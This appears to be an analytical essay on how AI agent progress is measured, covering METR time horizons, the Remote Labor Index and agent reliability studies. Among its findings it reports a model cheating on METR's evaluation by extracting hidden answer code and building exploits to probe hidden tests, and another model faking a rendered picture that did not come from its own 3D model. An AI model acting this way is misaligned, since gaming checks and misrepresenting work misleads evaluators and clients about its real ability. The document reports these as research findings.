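The first five rows of the table come from METR (2026), which revised the estimates in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row is less certain because it comes from a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays another outlet's account of METR's November update.

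| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
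| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not reported |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled more than nine times in three and a half years, or about once every four and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In the January revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The models were no better, so progress looked faster mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The horizon still grew exponentially on both sets of tasks. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve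 fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if its tasks include some that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the upper end of its range was 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

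The evidence for how long people take on long tasks is also weak. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Timing people is expensive, and the cost per task doubles each time the horizon doubles. Four people attempting a 40-hour task would need 160 hours of skilled work, or $24,000 at $150 an hour.

Capable agents can also cheat. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Better agents can find bugs in tests that earlier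 agents missed, so testers have to repair tests that used to work.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new set.

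### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent performs each step of a task correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to 50% when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, gives it the same chance of finishing a 693-step task, which is ten times as long.

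*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To double the number of steps it can complete, an agent has to halve its failure rate per step. If it starts at 99% accuracy, it needs 99.5% for the first doubling, 99.75% for the second and 99.875% for the third. The gains in accuracy shrink each time, even though task length keeps doubling. Whether the remaining problems get harder depends on how much work each halving takes, which neither measure shows.

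Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models follow the formula. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its running totals right when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although extra knowledge was no help.

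Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant failure rate was wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When all of these were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. The largest models showed almost none of this decline. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

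Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It had looked like an obstacle that grew with the length of the task and that larger models would not remove. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could do more than six. With it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every 10,000 additions.

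A short conventional program could do these additions without errors, and an agent with a command line could write one. Real software work also requires planning, and it lets an agent notice and undo mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a change in training reduced one cause of failure on long tasks, but not that agents can handle long projects.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

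With a half-life h, the probability of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a 70th and the 99.9% horizon about a 700th. On a task of fixed length, each added nine of reliability requires a half-life ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. Ord calculated that this would take about two years if the half-life doubled every seven months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about one year.

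The half-life model partly answers a common criticism of METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart "does not address" reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Under this model, the chart does address reliability indirectly, because an agent whose half-life grows from 1 hour to 40 hours improves from 50% to 98% success on one-hour tasks.

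But a constant failure rate fits the results for Claude Opus 4.5 badly. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. It would also imply 94% success on 27-minute tasks, so the agent failed on them about three times as often as predicted. The agent solved many long tasks, which raised its 50% horizon, but it still failed at some short ones. An employer who needed 80% reliability would have got far less from it than the 50% horizon suggested. Both estimates are uncertain, though, and the range for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

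Ord later gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its probability of success is

2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. People therefore do worse than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very short tasks and better on very long ones. Their advantage on long tasks may come from being better at repairing earlier mistakes.

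For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but setting k to 0.6 reduces that to about 15 seconds. Ord adds that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with the reliability that much real work requires.

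### Failing at particular tasks

An agent's failure rate can also appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks. With a single failure rate for all tasks, it would complete under 1% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25% of them because it still has an even chance on the easier kind.

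The preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations, and proposes comparing repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the risk of failure rises during a task.

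Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls. The older data pointed to a rising risk for the five most capable models it covered. The newer data gave the same result for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. All these results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that repeated attempts are independent. Even if the assumptions hold, the risk may rise because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people, rather than because errors build up, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

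Zhao also notes that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent cannot do, rather than from random errors. To make agents reliable, engineers have to find and fix these weaknesses, much as they do with the unexpected situations that driverless cars encounter.

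### Does each doubling get harder?

Anyone who extends METR's chart must assume something about how hard later doublings will be. That includes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Ten doublings would move an agent from tasks that take one person a working week to tasks that take about 20 years. The table shows how long those ten doublings would take if the first took four months.

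| Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 26 months |
| Always 4 months | 40 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 64 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would pass any given length before then. This might happen if, past some length, tasks require no new skills. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, growth keeps slowing, but the horizon still has no upper limit, so the gap can close, as it does for the slower runners on Novella's field.

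So far, the doubling time for task length has shortened. In early 2026 a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts from a month earlier felt "much too conservative". The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached about twice that by the autumn.

Some of the earlier growth in AI's time horizon was easier than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with the time people need. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in task length added a roughly constant amount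 of difficulty. Growth stayed fast in this range, with the horizon rising from 1 hour to 5.3 hours between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

But the companies may have kept up this pace by spending much more. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can increase this training fiftyfold within the same budget by raising the share from 1% to 50%, but after that it can at most double the training unless its whole budget grows. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

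### The cost of long runs

Long tasks can also require much more work than their length suggests. Suppose an agent has a half-life of five hours, its attempts are independent, and failures can be detected only at the end. A five-hour task takes two attempts on average, or 10 hours of work. A 20-hour task takes 16 attempts, or 320 hours. If someone can check the work every five hours, the agent has to repeat only the part that failed, and the 20-hour task takes 40 hours of work. Checking cuts the work by seven-eighths, but if only a person can check, the agent is no longer working autonomously. Repeated attempts help less in practice than in this example, since an agent that fails a task once often fails it every time.

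The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than people only below that budget. METR compared the two on one problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people now need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed.

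METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, so the best agents were competitive on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones. The limit did rise between generations of models. However, the human cost is very uncertain, and the contest's volunteers had already found 77 improvements, so the record was hard to beat.

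### Other fields, and work that tests cannot judge

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including some for computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from very different levels, and more slowly in driving. Karpathy's recollection of gaining two or three nines of reliability in five years at Tesla is consistent with this, since it implies that the distance between failures doubled every six to nine months, compared with about four months for the horizons of software agents. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

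Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. Programs can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes carry a penalty. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion goes too far, since agents now complete fixed tasks that were far beyond them two years earlier. But the testers' times are a poor guide to everyday work, because the testers come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and a colleague who knows the project might need much less.

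Automatic scoring also makes agents look better than they are. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Code that passed the tests was often not fit to merge into the project's shared code. A test may check that a new feature works, but not whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code. Time-horizon analysis also failed on freelance projects. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks have grown far more slowly than METR's.

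METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may partly explain why models do better at coding, because it works best where a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. If so, the training that helped models complete longer software tasks may do much less for work that depends on judgment. One round of tests cannot show how fast models are improving at that work.

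## Freelance projects done from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index measures how many paid freelance projects AI agents can complete by themselves. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025. It covers work such as logos and architects' drawings. Programs can check whether code runs, but they cannot reliably check whether a client would pay for this kind of work.

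To build the test described in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. One project, shown in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold.

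An agent gets the brief and the files and has to do everything else. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it, with the majority verdict counting. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

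Completing a freelance project is closer to autonomy than passing an exam. An exam divides the subject into clear questions and gives credit for each correct answer. A freelancer has to plan the work, choose the software, produce every file and notice mistakes, and a client who ordered a 60-second advertisement will not accept one in which only 50 seconds are good. The goal also stays fixed, because every agent is given the same projects and compared with the same human versions. The researchers keep all but ten of the projects private to stop models from training on the answers.

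But the test leaves out much of what freelancers do, including projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for results. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The briefs are also unusually complete because they come from people who had already finished the job. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

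### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table gives the best score at four points in time. The November figure comes from the 10 November 2026 leaderboard, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same number.

| Reported | Best agent | Succeeded | Failed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% | 1 to 39 |
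| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 95.8% | 1 to 23 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 84.2% | 1 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 1 to 1.4 |

The first reports of the July result, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% rather than 15.8%. The difference is less than one project in 240.

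The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold by July and nearly fourfold more by November. Over the same 12 months or so, the share of failed projects fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a cut of only 40%, or about a fifth of a nine. Odds are useful for comparing the pace of progress at different levels, because even a large improvement barely changes the failure rate when almost everything fails. But the claim that the gap never closes is about the work machines still cannot do, so the share of failures matters more here. By that measure, agents closed two-fifths of the gap on this test in about a year.

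The decline in the failure rate has not slowed so far. The rate fell by 13 percentage points in the first eight months and by 25 in the next four. As failures become rare, the odds of success rise by nearly the same factor as the failure rate falls. Going from 90% to 99% success, for example, raises the odds elevenfold and cuts failures tenfold. If the odds kept rising 3.75-fold every four months, the success rate would reach 73%, then 91%, then 97%, and pass 99% after 16 months. Four months of data cannot support this forecast, but it shows that a small early fall in failures is compatible with rapid progress later.

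The Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. That fits the past year, when the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings. The article points out that this cannot continue for long because the score cannot exceed 100%. One more doubling would already bring it to 83%.

The November jump also depends on a single model, Fable 5.2. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Without Fable 5.2, the best odds would have risen by only about 44% since July. Scale publishes no margin of error, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, chance alone could move Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% by about six points either way, far too little to explain its lead over Opus 5.5.

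### How much of the gain came from better conditions

The agents of 2026 also had more resources than those of 2025. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) cost more. Agents could work on each project for up to 24 hours, using a full Linux desktop where they could click and type in more than 30 professional programs.

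The Center also added what it calls a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. One agent does the project, and a second opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists faults like a demanding client. The first agent then revises its work, and the cycle repeats until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center found that the loop improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

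A scaffold alone can make a large difference at low scores. At the launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects (four) through a command line and 0.8% (two) through a graphical desktop. The July results do not include an older model under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise since 2025 came from the models. Better conditions cannot explain all of it, because Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 in July with the same scaffold, though with a larger budget. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. Anthropic's page does not give the scaffold or the budget for either score.

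A gain from a better scaffold counts as much toward autonomy as a gain from a better model, provided no person steps in. The loop meets this condition because the critic is also an AI agent. A larger budget matters more for the second question, whether each further step costs more.

On this test, the maximum spending per successful project has fallen. With a limit of $30 per attempt and a 2.5% success rate, a client who paid for every attempt would have spent up to $1,200 for each acceptable result. That maximum was about $950 with Fable 5 in July and $600 with Opus 4.8. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the true figures are lower, but they are still poor value compared with the professionals' median price of $200, especially since the first successes were on cheap projects. The six projects Manus completed had cost $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, when people did them.

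These figures leave out the cost of developing the models and checking their work. But prices per token can fall while models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a 20% lower price for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

### Longer projects were no harder for agents

METR's time horizon is based on the finding that agents fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. In July, the Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern and did not find it. Agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but a steep decline like the one in METR's tasks would probably have been visible.

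The reason seems to be the variety of the work. July's models could not transcribe a piece of music, which may take a skilled person little time, or playtest a real-time computer game. But they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

This makes progress harder to forecast. If length determined difficulty, an agent that mastered 10-hour projects would be close to mastering 12-hour ones, and researchers could extend the trend. In freelance work, the next project an agent learns to do may be a short one that it used to fail because it lacked a skill, such as hearing separate instruments. If several projects fail for the same reason, one new skill could raise the score suddenly. But each failure may also have its own cause, as with Koopman's second car, and agents would then master the remaining projects slowly. The single jump to 41.3%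 looks more like the first possibility, but this is a guess without a list of the projects that Fable 5.2 completed.

### Why automated judging failed

At the launch, a human evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluators needed about 137 hours in total to assess one agent on all 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, a capable AI agent that opened both versions in the right software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its results matched the 3.3% success rate that human evaluators had found for four earlier models.

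The judge then greatly overrated two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted about 43 projects and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances, or about two-thirds, were wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can show which of two agents is better, but not how many projects either can do.

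The Center explains that judging such work requires the same skills as doing it. One client wanted a bathroom redesign with a realistic picture rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the geometry in the 3D file, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The critic in the worker-critic loop may miss such faults for the same reason. The calibration probably made this worse. The earlier models' work was mostly bad in obvious ways, so a threshold that separated good from bad there could easily pass work that only looked good.

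Human judgment may also become less dependable as the work improves. At the launch, evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this risk by rechecking every project that the evaluators had accepted. They expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

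Each check is therefore getting harder, but a client needs fewer of them. At a 2.5% success rate, someone who took 11.4 minutes to check each result would need 7.6 hours to find one acceptable project. At 41.3%, it would take 28 minutes. Even if each check took ten times as long, the total would be lower than in 2025. A real client would probably need longer per check than the evaluators, who had a professional's version for comparison.

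### The projects that still fail

Many of the early failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some had several of these faults. A video might last eight seconds instead of eight minutes, or a house might look different from one picture to the next. Agents often could not check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and web development, where they would have to look at the result or use it.

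By July the faults were less obvious. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude and rounded, in a design a professional would not deliver. The Center published three of the model's projects as examples and said a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects in November were still those with many files that have to fit together, such as construction drawings or a 3D house that must look right from every side. Programming projects also often failed. The article lists sound effects, logos, reports and data collection as the most successful kinds of work. Scale had already given almost the same list at the launch, so the article's list does not show where the newer successes came from. Some of them may be in 3D design. On BenchCAD 2.1, a computer-aided design test, Fable 5.2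 scored 75% without tools, compared with 49% for the best earlier Claude model, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He found these weaknesses harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors. In this sense, the remaining problems have become harder. Anyone can report that a file won't open, and an engineer can test the repair, but a dull design is much harder to diagnose and fix. But clients expected good design and consistent drawings long before AI agents existed, so progress has exposed these problems rather than created them.

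Work inside an organisation may be harder still, because nobody has gathered everything the worker needs in advance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the background themselves. In an earlier trial in February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it. By October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

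### When researchers replace a test

Partial credit explains part of the gap between earning 65% of the marks and finishing a job. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89% when partly finished tasks count and 55% when only complete ones do. The same performance falls 11 or 45 percentage points short of a perfect score, depending on the scoring rule.

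Changing the test can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, an older test of computer use, according to figures from Anthropic's documentation that a reader posted in Hacker News' *System Card*. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that Fable 5 scored 22.0% that month on Agents' Last Exam, a new test of professional work on computers. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that it scored zero on the new test's hardest tier. Switching from the older test to the newer one widens the gap to a perfect score from 15 to 78 percentage points without any change in the model.

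If researchers replace a test whenever the best agent reaches 80%, and design each new one so that the same agent starts at 20%, the latest score will always lie between 20% and 80%. Each rise from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. In a simple model where progress multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, three such tests multiply them by 4,096, so agents would go from completing a task about once in 4,000 attempts to completing it half the time. A person who follows only the latest test could miss this and conclude that agents have been stuck halfway for years.

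Researchers have good reasons for replacing tests, since a test can no longer rank models when they all score close to 100%. Hong and colleagues note that designers often calibrate benchmarks to what AI could previously do rather than to human performance, and that companies sometimes train models for particular tests. New tests can also cover parts of a job that older ones missed. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam with advice from more than 300 specialists, because high scores on academic tests had not led to comparable effects on work. Agents' low scores on it are evidence of real weaknesses, but they do not show that agents have stopped improving.

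Even the ranking of the models can depend on the test. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but completed fewer than half as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. The index has kept the same 240 projects since 2025. If agents eventually complete most of them, researchers will have good reason to add the client meetings and teamwork that the index leaves out. Scores may then fall sharply even though the agents are no worse.

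## Agents left to act without supervision

In the freelance test, people inspected every result before deciding whether a client would accept it. In other jobs, the agent issues the refund or changes the booking itself before anyone checks. An agent that gets 90% of these actions right may be unfit to work alone if nobody can tell which 10% will go wrong, but it could still be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work.

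In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents' reliability has kept pace with their accuracy, the share of tasks they get right. They used two benchmarks to compare 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

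The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with small changes. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, rearranged the data, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.
- Predictability is how well the agent's own confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
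- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks the rules of the job and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. With four successes, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. With three, the score is only 0.04. The researchers average the scores over all tasks. Suppose two agents succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, so it scores 1, and an employer could safely give it those 60. The other completes every task in three attempts out of five, so it scores 0.04, and the employer cannot rely on it for any task.

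### What changed in two years

Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of new models. The Princeton group's results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages scores across the two benchmarks. On those averages, the 15 agents ranged from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

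The table compares GPT-5.5 with Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model that had the lowest accuracy of the 15. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5*, and the GAIA figures from Princeton's *Benchmark*. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

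| | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The gains look small partly because the scale leaves little room for improvement. Haiku already scored 0.70 for reliability on τ-bench, a simulated service desk, so no later model could gain more than 0.30. GPT-5.5 achieved about 60% of that possible gain and cut the share of failed tasks by 74%. On GAIA, which uses the open web, it achieved about a third of the possible gain and cut failures by 57%. Reliability therefore improved less than accuracy on both tests, but the difference was much smaller on τ-bench. Rabanser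 and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions may make consistent behaviour easier.

An agent can also score high for reliability while failing most tasks. One agent scored 0.82 for reliability on GAIA, ahead of GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of only 25.7%. Such an agent is easy to manage because it failed at mostly the same tasks every time and its confidence was a fair guide to when it would fail.

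Most agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may search for something else. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but perform them in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways.

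### Whether capability is enough

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. Some people therefore object that reliability needs no separate measurement because it will come with capability. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently, like the two that each succeed in 60% of their attempts. The researchers also expect agents to remain short of perfect scores because the field keeps designing harder benchmarks. These matter less to an employer with a fixed job, such as an airline processing refunds, because they don't make that job harder.

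The consistency formula shows that the objection holds only at high accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a gets its lowest possible score, (2a − 1)², when its success rate is the same on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. A very accurate agent must therefore be consistent, but an agent that is right 80% of the time may not be.

The formula also explains some of the apparent lack of progress. Because Haiku failed at nearly everything on GAIA, its consistency score could not have been lower than 0.55. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63% of its attempts, so its score could have been as low as 0.07. Measured from those minimums, Haiku got 64% of the way to a perfect score and GPT-5.5 got 57%. On τ-bench both models had a minimum of 0.35, because one succeeded about as often as the other failed. Haiku got 63% of the way there and GPT-5.5 got 74%. So consistency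 improved a little on one test, and it should rise on both if accuracy keeps rising.

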